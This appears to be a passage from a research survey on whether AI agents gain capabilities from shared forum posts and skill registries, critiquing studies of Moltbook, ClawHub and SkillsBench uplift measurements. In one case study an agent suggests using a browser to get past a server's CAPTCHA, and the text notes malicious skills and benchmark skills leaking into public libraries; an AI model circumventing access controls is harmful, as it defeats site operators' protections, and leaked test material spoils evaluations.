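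The same paper compares Moltbook's technology posts with 5,211 discussions that people started on GitHub. The agents' posts had fewer code blocks, software versions, error messages and steps for reproducing a problem, and they hedged less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people often open a GitHub discussion when something has broken, and the GitHub sample came only from large, established projects. The Moltbook posts also cover little more than the forum's first three days. The missing details still matter for reuse, because a command that works on one machine may fail on another.

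Links are another sign of usable material. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found a link in 12.9% of about 232,000 posts from the first 12 days. The most common destination was Moltbook itself, with 13,352 links. Another 4,674 links went to GitHub pages, and 1,700 went to raw GitHub files, which an agent can fetch and run directly. At most about 3% of posts therefore pointed to code on GitHub. The share of usable posts could be higher, because some techniques fit in the post itself.

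Much of the forum is repetition and filler. Saber Zerhoudi and colleagues at the University of Passau collected 370,737 posts for *Behind the Prompt*. Of these, 32.9% were duplicates with an identical title and body, and a filter rejected 51.3% as low quality. Only 14.1% met the researchers' standard for fine-tuning text, which doesn't measure whether a post would help an agent with a problem. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* used a different test, which looks for greetings, spam and predictable filler, and classed only 4.7% of posts as having little substance.

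Comments did far worse on that test. An automated method classed 47.9% of them as having little substance and could not assign a topic to another 14.4%, for a total of 62.3%. The classification was not checked against human judgement, and a comment without a clear topic may still contain a useful correction.

Technical posts on Moltbook seem to repeat less than other posts. Removing exact copies from the 5,237 technology posts in *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* eliminated only 5% of them. Much of the forum's bulk posting came from cryptocurrency schemes. Chen and colleagues found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts between two of their data collections, and that 87% of those posts matched spam keywords, mainly ones related to creating tokens.

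Agents can't rely on votes to find good posts. *Form Without Function* found almost no correlation between a post's upvotes and its length (0.06) or whether it contained a link (0.02). Length and links are poor measures of quality, but there is clearer evidence in the number of downvotes, which was only 0.6% of the number of upvotes. Agents hardly ever mark a post as wrong. The file they fetch at each heartbeat includes the instruction to "upvote generously".

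A forum with a low average can still contain many useful posts. *Form Without Function* covers 1.3 million posts from 40 days. If one in a hundred contained a working technique, there would be 13,000 of them. The low average matters much more to an agent that browses whatever the feed shows it than to one that searches for a particular error message, or to an evaluator who picks out the best posts in advance.

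### Mentions that spread like an infection

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi et al., March 2026) tried to measure how far capabilities spread on Moltbook by using keywords to track mentions of 47 capabilities over the forum's first 12 days. It classed 29 as benign (such as GitHub and Python), 11 as dual-use (such as trading and automation), and 7 as risky (such as prompt injection and exploits). Of the 46,872 agents in the data, 18,350 mentioned at least one of the 47.

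The researchers use a model from epidemiology to describe how mentions of a capability spread between communities. A community becomes active when an agent there mentions the capability, and becomes susceptible again when the discussion stops. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the number of communities that one active community would activate if all the others were susceptible. Mentions spread if R0 is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

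In the standard version of this model, active communities set off others at a rate β and fall quiet at a rate γ. The share of communities that are active, i, then changes at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

The share settles where 1 − i = γ/β. Since R0 is β/γ, it follows that R0 = 1/(1 − i). Zerhoudi and colleagues use a formula of the same form:

R0 = 1/(1 − f)

Here f is the share of the 18,350 agents who had mentioned a capability in the group by the end of the 12 days. (In the earlier formula, f was the chance that an agent comes across a technique.) For dual-use capabilities f was 0.717, so R0 = 1/(1 − 0.717) = 3.53. The same calculation gave 2.33 for benign capabilities and 1.26 for risky ones.

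The formula can't produce a value below 1, so these numbers are less alarming than they look next to seasonal influenza, which the paper puts at 1.2 to 1.4. If one agent in a hundred has mentioned a capability, f is 0.01 and R0 is 1.01, even if that agent never persuaded anyone. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the size of R0 is what matters, but the size depends heavily on which agents they count. When they divide by all 46,872 agents instead of the 18,350, the dual-use figure falls from 3.53 to 1.39.

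Also, f does not match the quantity in the epidemic model, which is the share of communities active at a given moment and can fall over time. Zerhoudi and colleagues count every agent that has ever mentioned the capability, so their count can only rise. An agent that mentioned Python once on the first day still counts on the twelfth.

The paper also concludes that mentions resist suppression, but this result has a more serious problem. Under the paper's stated rule, cutting transmission by 30% should cut R0 by 30%, to 2.47 for dual-use capabilities and 0.88 for risky ones, so risky mentions would die out. The paper instead reports 2.01 for dual-use capabilities, and no group below 1 even after a 70% cut. Its figures match a calculation that reduces f instead of R0: 1/(1 − 0.7 × 0.717) = 2.01. That calculation can't bring R0 below 1 however large the cut, so the result doesn't show whether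 moderation would work.

In a separate, more informative test, the researchers shuffled the times of the mentions 1,000 times while keeping fixed which agent had posted in which community. If agents mention a capability independently of each other, the real timing should look much like the shuffled timing. The two differed for dual-use capabilities (p < 0.001) and benign ones (p = 0.005), but chance could easily explain the timing for risky capabilities (p = 0.993).

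This is reasonable evidence that mentions of benign and dual-use capabilities cluster in time, as they would if agents picked them up from each other. But the same pattern could appear if agents have similar instructions, or if their owners all hear about a new trading tool on the same day. Trading was one of the dual-use capabilities, and interest in tokens surged on the forum during this period.

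Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning a skill doesn't show that an agent has acquired it. They treat exposure as a precondition for adoption, and the rate of exposure as an upper limit on how fast capabilities can spread. But mentions are an imperfect measure of exposure too. An agent can read a post and use its contents without mentioning them, and an agent that writes about Python almost certainly knew Python before it joined the forum. The study offers some evidence that topics spread, but no evidence of how much any agent's pass rate changed.

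### Whether agents keep what they read

In Chen and colleagues' study of agents as informal learners, how-to posts drew an average of 47.5 comments in the first 11 days, more than any other kind of post. Their share of all posts grew over the next ten days, and posts in general became longer.

In absolute numbers, how-to posts fell from about 2,500 a day in the first period to about 600 in the last. Across all topics, the average number of comments per post dropped from 31.7 to 1.7, and in the final week more than half of the posts had none. Most comments (93%) responded to the original post rather than to another comment. Chen and colleagues say they cannot measure whether agents learn from the posts or comments.

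One reason to doubt it is that, as described earlier, OpenClaw doesn't save forum posts to memory by default. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* also examines the files of one OpenClaw agent. Its identity files, tool descriptions and standing instructions took up about 25,300 tokens before it read any posts, and a typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the total. This small share is weak evidence that posts have little effect, since a user's request may be just as short and the agent still acts on it. The 4,000-character limit on the text that tools return is a more practical obstacle, because it may cut off a long tutorial.

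But OpenClaw agents can save what they read. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic step in which OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before the harness compresses its context. An agent that considers a forum tip important could save it then, or at any other time. By default, agents still tend to forget what they read, and how often they save it instead is unknown.

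*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that individual agents don't adapt meaningfully when they take part in Moltbook. The meaning of their posts changes only modestly, and feedback doesn't lead them to improve. But these findings concern what agents write, and an agent could install a useful skill without posting any differently.

*Form Without Function* found that agents ignored the platform's general advice, such as to upvote good posts or stay on topic, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist that agents execute. Hard limits on posting changed behaviour at once. If agents treat each other's advice the same way, a tip in a post will do little unless someone turns it into a skill or a standing instruction. The study also found that 93% of the agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent before the study's 40 days were over, which leaves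 little time for gradual learning.

Most forum posts probably have no lasting effect on agents that read them without human involvement. But a person who sees a good post can install the skill from it on an agent's machine, even if the agent doesn't remember the post.

### Who directs the posting

People seem to be closely involved in much of what agents post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent acting without human prompting should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of each author's posting intervals by their mean, counting a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 54.8% were human-influenced by this measure, 15.3% were autonomous, and 29.9%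 fell between.

These shares depend on the method. A version dated five days earlier covered a shorter period and included authors with as few as three posts. In that version, Li put 36.8% in the human-influenced group and 26.5% in the autonomous one. Irregular posters also had more promotional text and more throwaway owner accounts, which supported the method. In the later, larger dataset, neither content nor ownership was significantly related to timing.

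Li's main remaining evidence comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular posters, as one would expect if people were prompting them. But the outage itself makes an agent's timing irregular. An agent with 20 intervals of four hours and one of 44 hours scores about 1.4, well into the human-influenced range, unless the calculation leaves out the gap.

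Irregular timing can also come from a script. *Form Without Function* examined the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of its study period and found that 99 of them acted at irregular intervals. Their typical interval was under four minutes, and one agent's was about a hundredth of a second, so no person was typing those prompts. A few such accounts can produce much of the record. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments before the platform intervened.

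Evidence other than timing patterns within an account also points to human involvement. The exposed database showed about 17,000 people behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and for a time anyone could post as any agent. Brach and colleagues cite an analysis in which activity peaks during North American and European business hours. People clearly direct a good deal of the posting, but none of these methods gives a reliable percentage.

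*Behind the Prompt* argues that no outside observer can tell whether an agent wrote a given post independently. If the agent's owner had privately told it to write about that topic, in that style, at that time, the text, timing, votes and replies could look exactly the same. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the evidence that separates the two cases is in private instructions.

An agent that reacts to a news event faster than a person could write and send an instruction probably acted alone, but a slow reaction doesn't show whether a person was involved. Researchers can also ask owners, as *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) does in interviews about how they shape their agents' posts. A post reporting a successful technique may be an agent's work log, its owner's advertisement or a mixture of the two, so anyone estimating capability can only find out whether the technique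 works by running it.

### A skill that passed from one agent to another

Shapira and colleagues documented a case in which one agent taught another a technique and the second agent did run it. They set up OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, connected them to the chat service Discord, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. An agent called Doug had worked out, with help from people, how to download research papers. The researchers then prompted Doug to teach this to Mira, which ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, but on a machine that was set up differently.

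Doug first sent a command for downloading a paper from the preprint server arXiv. The resulting file was only 1.9 kilobytes, so Mira inspected it and found a CAPTCHA page (a test meant to block automated visitors) instead of the paper. Fetching the paper's abstract page gave the same result. Mira's machine had no browser, so it couldn't use Doug's browser method either.

Mira reported all this and asked how Doug dealt with the server. Doug replied that the same paper had downloaded without trouble on its own machine, perhaps by luck. It suggested asking a person for the file, trying a different address for the server, or using a browser to get past the CAPTCHA, and posted a script for setting up the browser. Mira tried the different address, and that worked.

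This is good evidence that one agent's experience can help another complete a task, at least when people arrange the lesson, but it doesn't show how much the lesson helped. Both agents ran on the same model, so Mira might have found the other address alone after a few more attempts, and the researchers did not run a comparison without Doug. They also report only one such transfer, and no test of whether Mira could still use the skill in a new session.

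The first failure is probably the most useful part for judging forums. Neither agent knew that Doug's command worked only because the server hadn't blocked Doug's machine. Mira succeeded because it could describe the error and get an answer. This kind of exchange is rare on Moltbook. *Form Without Function* reports that 91.4% of authors never comment in their own threads, so an agent whose first attempt fails will usually get no help from the one that posted the method. Such failures are more likely when a post gives few details about the system the method ran on.

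### What the registries record

Registries provide better records than forums because they hold the actual files and count downloads. On 20 August 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 47,645 records from claude-plugins.dev, a community site for Claude Code plugins and skills, and 76,780 from ClawHub (*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, 2026). They then narrowed the collection to skills they could compare in experiments.

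| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| Both registries | 124,425 |
| Complete name, description and body | 113,972 |
| At least 100 downloads | 65,048 |
| English only | 40,412 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 37,596 |

The two registries thus hold 124,425 listings, including incomplete ones and copies of the same skill, but only 37,596 distinct English skills with some sign of use. Each count is right for some purpose, though the smaller one leaves out Chinese skills that might work perfectly well. A count of SKILL.md files across GitHub would measure something different, because developers copy registry skills into their own projects and each copy would add to the total.

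The date matters just as much, because the registry grew quickly. Chen and colleagues reproduce an agent's post from Moltbook's first days that mentions a scan of all 286 skills then in the registry. Later in February, they put ClawHub at more than 3,000 skills. By August it had 76,780 records. An evaluation that included every ClawHub skill in February would have covered only a small part of what the same model could find there six months later, although nobody knows how much of the added material was new technique.

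Fifty-seven percent of the complete records had at least 100 downloads, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence of actual use. A download is better evidence than a forum mention because it makes the skill's files available to an agent. But some downloads may come from automated scanners or people copying whole registries, and an agent may never open a skill that its user has installed. Ranking skills by installs, as skills.sh does, can also make popular skills more popular regardless of their quality.

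A download count also doesn't show whether a skill helped the agents that opened it. On 37% of tasks in tests by Cheng and colleagues, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Some published skills are malicious. Registry operators could learn more by recording how often agents open each skill and whether they then finish the task, but the operators still wouldn't know how many of those agents would have finished without it.

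## Measuring the gain from a shared skill with paired runs

The direct way to test whether a skill helps is to run the same agent on the same task with and without it, and compare the pass rates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) was the first large benchmark built around this comparison. In its latest version, skills that people had chosen for each task raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points.

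### How the comparison works

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from contributors in industry and universities, such as analysing earthquake records, repairing software builds and filling in court forms. Each task comes with its data, a reference solution, an automatic checker and a folder of skills. The comparison goes like this:

1. Choose a configuration, meaning one model in one harness, such as GPT-5.5 in Codex.
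2. Start a fresh container, an isolated environment that holds the task's data and software. Give the agent the written task but no skills, and let it work until it submits a result.
3. Run the checker, which in nearly all cases records a plain pass or fail.
4. Repeat in new containers until there are three runs.
5. Do the same with the skill folder in the container and everything else unchanged. The task text never mentions the skills, so the agent has to decide for itself whether to open them.
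6. Average the three runs for each task, then average those scores over the 87 tasks.

If r(t, c, i) is the result of run i on task t in condition c, the pass rate for that condition is

P(c) = (1/87) Σₜ [ (1/3) Σᵢ r(t, c, i) ]

The gain is P(with skills) − P(without skills). When every task has three runs, averaging by task first gives the same answer as pooling all the runs. The two can differ when runs are missing, because pooling counts a task with three surviving runs three times as much as a task with one. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) also weights tasks equally in its tests on office and customer-service work. It compares each task's average with and without skills, so individual runs don't need to be paired.

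Pairing by task stops differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time whether or not it has the skill. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) points out that all three runs without the skill will then pass 34% of the time (0.7³). If they do, and one of the three runs with the skill fails, the skill will appear to lower the pass rate by 33 percentage points. The result for a single task in a single configuration therefore shows very little, and the benchmark relies on averages over many such results.

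How timeouts are counted also affects the baseline. Li and colleagues count a timeout as a failure only when they have no finished run to use instead. BenchFlow, which maintains the benchmark, excludes timeouts from its public leaderboard. In one batch of the public data, Zhang and Long found that the pass rate without skills was 26.4% when they counted timeouts as failures and 31.7% when they left them out.

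### Results with curated skills

Across 18 configurations, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The 16.2-point average cited earlier comes from the benchmark's February 2026 version, which had different numbers of tasks and configurations, so the two figures don't form a trend. The table shows some of the latest results.

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain | Normalised gain |
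|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 pp | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 pp | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 pp | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 pp | 19.1% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 pp | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 pp | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 pp | 4.9% |
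| Mean of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 pp | 25.5% |

The last column gives the share of the remaining room for improvement that the skills filled:

g = [P(with skills) − P(without skills)] / [1 − P(without skills)]

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, g = (0.665 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.197 / 0.532, or 37%. The agent failed 53.2% of the time without skills, and adding them removed a little over a third of those failures.

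The mean of the 18 normalised gains is 25.5%, but applying the formula to the mean pass rates gives 16.6 / 66.1, or 25.1%. The results differ because the first method divides each configuration's gain by that configuration's own room to improve. Suppose skills take one agent from 20% to 30% and another from 80% to 90%. Their normalised gains are 12.5% and 50%, with a mean of 31%. Their average pass rate goes from 50% to 60%, a normalised gain of 20%, because using the average gives more weight to the agent with more room to improve. The two methods nearly agree for SkillsBench because most of its configurations start from fairly similar scores.

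Percentage points are usually safer than normalised gain for adjusting a score in an evaluation report, because normalised gain can make a small improvement sound large. For example, an improvement from 96% to 98% is a normalised gain of 50%.

Skills also let weaker models overtake stronger ones that lacked them. MiniMax M2.7 with skills scored 34.9%, slightly above GLM 5.1 without them. GLM 5.1 with skills scored 58.4%, beating every configuration without skills, including GPT-5.5 at 51.5%. An evaluator who tested only the strongest model, without skills, would have underestimated what a user of GLM 5.1 with skills could do on these tasks. When both models had skills, GPT-5.5 still led GLM 5.1 in OpenHands, but by 8.9 points, down from 18.8 when neither had them.

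### What the gain depends on

The ten tasks that improved most rose by 67 points on average and account for about 46% of the total gain. The other 77 rose by about 10 points on average. Adding the overall average gain of 16.6 points to a score on a different set of tasks would therefore give a poor estimate of the score with skills, even if the skills were equally good.

Li and colleagues also selected tasks and skills in ways that favour a large gain. They rejected submitted tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and those on which skills made no measurable difference. They took skills from the top quarter of their quality scale. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 out of 12 on that scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The average gain therefore describes tasks on which good skills were expected to help, which is reasonable for a benchmark that compares how well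 agents use skills.

The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less about specialised scientific procedures in training, so skills add more there. This fits the earlier point that unfamiliar facts help more than general advice, although the tasks in these domains also differ in other ways.

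The 18.9-point gain in cybersecurity is very weak evidence about how much shared skills would help an attacker. It is an average over only seven tasks, which are largely defensive, such as repairing known vulnerabilities and setting up software tests. Two of the seven, detecting intrusions and auditing software dependencies, gained 81.5 and 59.3 points, so the other five must have lost 1 or 2 points on average.

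The same model can gain different amounts from skills in different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same pass rate without skills in Claude Code and OpenHands, but skills raised it by 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. The model opened the task's skills somewhat more often in OpenHands (74% of runs against 68%), so failure to open them doesn't explain the smaller gain. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about 6 points by the benchmark's own formula, so some of the difference may be chance.

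Zhang and Long examined records from the benchmark's maintainers and found that OpenHands often listed 48 built-in skills alongside those for the task. It also listed them in four of the six "no-skill" runs in these records. The OpenHands baseline is therefore not strictly an agent without skills, so gains measured there are not directly comparable with those in Claude Code or Codex.

Tasks with compact skill files gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length files gained 21.5, while the five tasks with the longest files gained 0.7. Li and colleagues did not shorten the long files and rerun the tasks, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than file length.

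### Tasks that got worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared runs on these tasks and describe three patterns: the skill recommends a needlessly heavy method, it replaces a better approach the agent would have taken, or it leads the agent to a tool it can't debug. For example, the skill for a task about scheduling exams describes an optimisation model that would need at least 245,436 yes-or-no variables, while the reference solution uses a much lighter search. However, Zhang and Long did not check which method the agents had used, and found that agents ran out of time about equally often with the skill (25 of 46 runs) and without it (23 of 46).

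To see whether the losses were larger than chance would produce, Zhang and Long shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among the runs for each task and configuration. They did this 100,000 times and compared the real differences with the shuffled ones. Of the 83 tasks, 30 showed significant gains and none showed a significant loss. But with three runs per condition in 18 configurations, a test like this reliably detects only losses above roughly 24 points, so it could easily miss a skill that lowers the score on a task by 10 points.

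Some of the harm is probably real. In another test, Zhang and Long set aside one run from each condition and used the others to pick out cases where the skill seemed to hurt. In those cases, the average loss was 55.6 points in the runs used for selection and 6.9 points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.9) in the runs set aside. Most of the apparent harm was therefore due to chance. The data can't show which skills caused the rest.

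### Expertise or leaked answers

A skill could raise the pass rate by containing the answer, so SkillsBench forbids skills from including a task's filenames, constants or expected outputs, or the exact commands that solve it. A skill must serve a class of problems, and its author must have written it independently of the benchmark. An automated check screens each submission for leaks before a person reviews it.

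Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that some sets of skills nearly spell out the solution. In their example, the agent has to find the days when flooding occurred at US Geological Survey monitoring stations. One skill explains how to download the Survey's water levels. Another gives the web address of the National Weather Service's flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting flood days. Agents passed this task 1.9% of the time without the skills and 68.5% with them.

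None of these skills lists the answer, and all three would help someone studying other rivers. Together, though, they leave the agent little to work out for itself. (The case study by Li and colleagues instead credits a skill about fitting a statistical distribution to flood records, which doesn't match the three that Liu and colleagues describe.)

Zhang and Long point out that the flood task doesn't define a flood. The checker's expected answer is based on comparing each day's highest water level with the Weather Service's threshold for minor flooding. An agent that used another reasonable definition would probably fail, and only the skill specifies which definition to use.

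Zhang and Long found two similar cases and confirmed both by running the checker. One task asks for the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate, and the checker allows an error of 0.01 km. Three ways of calculating the distance for the same earthquake gave about 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km. Only the second passed, and it uses the map projection named in the skill. In a spreadsheet task, the checker reads stored results and ignores formulas. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, while the other passed three.

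The average score across these three tasks was 4.5% without skills and 73.0% with them. These tasks account for 17% of the total gain across the 28 configurations in Zhang and Long's data, and excluding them reduces the mean gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points. Most of the gain therefore remains, but the audit was not exhaustive, and Zhang and Long name two other tasks with very large gains that still need checking.

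Unstated rules inflate the gain mainly by lowering the baseline. An agent without the skill may understand the hydrology well and still fail because it can't guess the definition. In real work, the person who wanted the analysis could supply that definition in one sentence, and the skill would then add less. Zhang and Long published versions of the three prompts that state the rules, but their paper includes no runs with these prompts. Such runs would show how much of the gain remains.

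Liu and colleagues' objection is harder to settle, because knowing where to find the official thresholds is real expertise. The flood result fairly measures what an agent can do with an excellent skill for its task, but it is an overestimate for users who have only loosely related skills.

Benchmark skills can also end up in the community library. Open Skill Index's *Skillsbench flood-detection* reproduces a flood skill from the benchmark's repository, and ClawHub's *flood risk analysis flood detection* appears to be an installable copy of the same file. An evaluator who tested agents on SkillsBench with a copy of ClawHub would need to remove such files, or some agents would find skills that came from the test itself.

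### What the comparison leaves out

Skills add text to an agent's context, and SkillsBench has no runs with irrelevant text of the same length to control for this, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. *SkillCenter* (2026) used such a control, giving agents three irrelevant skills of matched length. Skills chosen by keyword search never did better than the irrelevant ones, and the right skill made a decisive difference only where the model lacked the knowledge. In web development, *Signal or Noise?* (2026) also used a control text of equal length and found a negative average effect, with gains in a small minority of cases and losses on easy tasks. Extra text can hardly explain a rise from zero to 80%, but it could matter for the many SkillsBench tasks with small gains or losses.

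The paired comparison measures the effect of making skills available, including in runs where the agent never opens them. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands passed 69% of the runs in which it opened a task skill and about 34% of the rest. The gap between those rates doesn't measure the effect of using a skill, because the agent chose when to open one and may have done so on tasks that differed in difficulty. Zhang (2026) explains this problem with such comparisons in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* Community uplift is an effect of availability, so the overall paired difference is the right measure of it.

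Skills can also change how many tokens an agent uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands averaged 1.8 million tokens per run without skills and 4.0 million with them, so some of its 19-point gain may come from the extra computation. Claude Opus 4.7 in the same harness used fewer tokens with skills and still improved. Someone with a fixed budget would need a comparison that caps total spending in both conditions.

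A pass doesn't show which part of a skill helped. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, broke skills into individual instructions and checked which ones applied during SkillsBench runs. On average, runs in the five configurations they examined exercised only 39% to 46% of the instructions. The rest could be useless or harmful on another task, and these results wouldn't show it.

SkillsBench shows what a good skill can add once someone has found it, because people had already chosen the right skills for each task. Its largest omission is therefore the search for skills. Each run also starts without memory of earlier work, and most models were tested in only one harness.

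### SkillBuffBench

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that covers all three omissions. The November paper describes the benchmark but has no results yet because the evaluation is still in progress.

Each agent attempts each task under three conditions: with no skills, with curated skills, and with an installed library from which it must choose skills itself. The gains from curated skills and from the library are each measured against the no-skills condition. If an agent passes 40% of the time without skills, 60% with curated skills and 45% with the library, the gains are 20 and 5 percentage points. The retained share, which is the fraction of the curated gain that remains when the agent has the more realistic access of the library, is 5/20, or 25%.

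Dong and colleagues also run every condition with memory on and off. With memory off, each run gets a new session and workspace and can't read anything an earlier run left behind. With memory on, the agent may use memories of tasks it has completed successfully. The effects of skills and memory need to be separated because an earlier note can contain the same procedure as a skill, and a simple comparison would then credit the skill with a success that came from the note. Memory also makes repeated runs hard to interpret, since the agent can learn from the first run before it starts the second.

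Finally, each of the 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, runs in each of four harnesses: Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Ginkley. With three skill conditions, two memory settings, four tasks and three repeats, the plan comes to 3,168 runs. Each task permits the same tools in every harness, because a harness with better tools could otherwise seem to benefit less from skills. This restriction also removes some of what people gain by choosing a particular harness.

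The main weakness is that there are only four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology. Dong and colleagues plan to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculating the gain. Four tasks allow only 35 different combinations, so the intervals will be crude however many runs there are. The researchers forbid skills from containing answers to particular tasks, as SkillsBench does. But they keep the text of the skills private because it belongs to the experts who contributed it, so outsiders won't be able to examine the files as Zhang and Long did for SkillsBench.

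## How much of the gain survives when agents must find the skill themselves

Liu and colleagues ran a comparison like the one planned for SkillBuffBench on 84 SkillsBench tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to search a large public collection that held no skill written for the task, it kept about a fifth of the gain from curated skills. Two other models kept none of it. In these tests, the agent picked its skills once and made one attempt. A user who tries several skills and keeps the best may gain much more from the same collection.

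### Six levels of access

Liu and colleagues gathered 34,198 public skills from two directories, skills.sh and SkillHub, keeping only those with permissive licences and removing duplicates. They ran each task three times at six levels of access. The retained shares in the table are measured against the curated gain, taken as the 15.8-point uplift in the standard SkillsBench setup (the second row).

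| What Claude Opus 4.6 had | Pass rate | Uplift | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 20.0 pp | 127% |
| Curated skills, free to choose | 51.2% | 15.8 pp | 100% |
| Curated skills mixed with distractors | 43.5% | 8.1 pp | 51% |
| A search of the collection, curated skills included | 40.1% | 4.7 pp | 30% |
| A search of the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 3.0 pp | 19% |
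| No skills | 35.4% | – | – |

The distractors were real skills that a search had returned for the same task, so they looked relevant.

The 19% of the gain retained in the last search depends as much on the curated skills as on the public ones. If SkillsBench's curated skills had been less closely tailored, the same 3.0 points would have been a larger share. The 3.0 points are therefore more useful than the 19% for adjusting a score, but only for tasks like these. They amount to only about eight of 252 runs, so the true uplift could be zero or twice as large.

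The other two models did worse. Kimi K2.5's pass rate was 38.9% with curated skills, 33.5% when it had to search for them, and 19.8% when it searched after the researchers had removed the curated skills, compared with 21.8% without any skills. Qwen3.5's rates under the same conditions were 31.6%, 26.7% and 19.7%, compared with 20.5% without skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more likely to follow unhelpful instructions that a stronger model would ignore. This is plausible, but Kimi fell only about five runs below its baseline and Qwen about two. It is safer to conclude that public skills gave them no measurable benefit.

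Even in the hardest condition, the models had help finding skills, because the researchers built a search tool and gave each model written instructions for using it. An agent in ordinary use may never look for a skill at all.

### Where the gain goes

Claude's score fell 17.0 points from the top row of the table to the last search setting. Liu and colleagues attribute parts of the loss to selection, retrieval and adaptation.

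Selection is the choice of which available skills to open. Claude lost 4.2 points when it was no longer told to load every skill, and another 7.7 when distractors were added to the curated skills. It opened all of a task's curated skills in 49% of runs without distractors and in 31% with them. Although the skills were on the disk, Claude often judged from their names and one-line descriptions that it didn't need them.

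Having to find the right skill in the collection lowered performance by 3.4 points. In the best method, Claude wrote its own queries, read the results and searched again, using tools that matched both keywords and meaning. This put 65.5% of the curated skills among the top five results. A single search by meaning, with the task description as the query, found 47.0%. Keyword search alone found 26.6%, even though Claude could revise its queries there too.

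Adaptation means making good use of a skill written for a different task. Removing the curated skills from the collection lowered Claude's score by only 1.7 points.

On these figures, selection accounts for 70% of the loss, but that share depends on the order of the steps. By the time the researchers removed the curated skills, Claude was opening a skill in only 44% of its runs, so removing them could lower its score only a little further. Kimi was opening skills in 70% of runs at the same stage, and removing the curated ones lowered its score by 13.7 points. For an agent that uses the skills it finds, the lack of a suitable one can be the largest source of loss.

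Opening more skills doesn't guarantee a better result either. When the curated skills were available, Kimi opened at least one in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude. Yet Kimi's pass rate was almost unchanged, at 38.5%, when it was told to load them all.

### What happens as the library grows

Public registries now hold far more skills than an agent can compare one by one. The clearest early test of this problem is by Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini saw a list of invented skills, each with a short description, and had to name the one that fitted a request. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, and about 20% of the time with 200. Li fits the decline with this curve:

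accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has fallen by half, and γ sets how steeply it falls. With values close to the fitted ones (α = 0.97, κ = 90 and γ = 1.7), the curve gives an accuracy of 90% for 20 skills (0.97 / 1.08) and 20% for 200 (0.97 / 4.89).

Similarity between skills reduced accuracy more than the number of skills did. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When half of the 20 were near-copies of the others, such as a skill for averaging numbers beside one for adding them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. Both models are now old, and they had to choose from one flat list without opening any of the skills, so the exact numbers are mostly of historical interest. The effect of similar skills has held up.

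Newer models also have trouble picking out the right skills, according to *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were given SkillsBench tasks with pools of 5 to 100 skills that always included the right ones. When the agents only had to name the useful skills, the share of their choices that were right fell from 70.0% to 63.7% as the pools grew. Distractors that resembled the right skills lowered accuracy more than larger pools did. In pools of five, the share was 53.1% with similar distractors and 78.1% with random ones.

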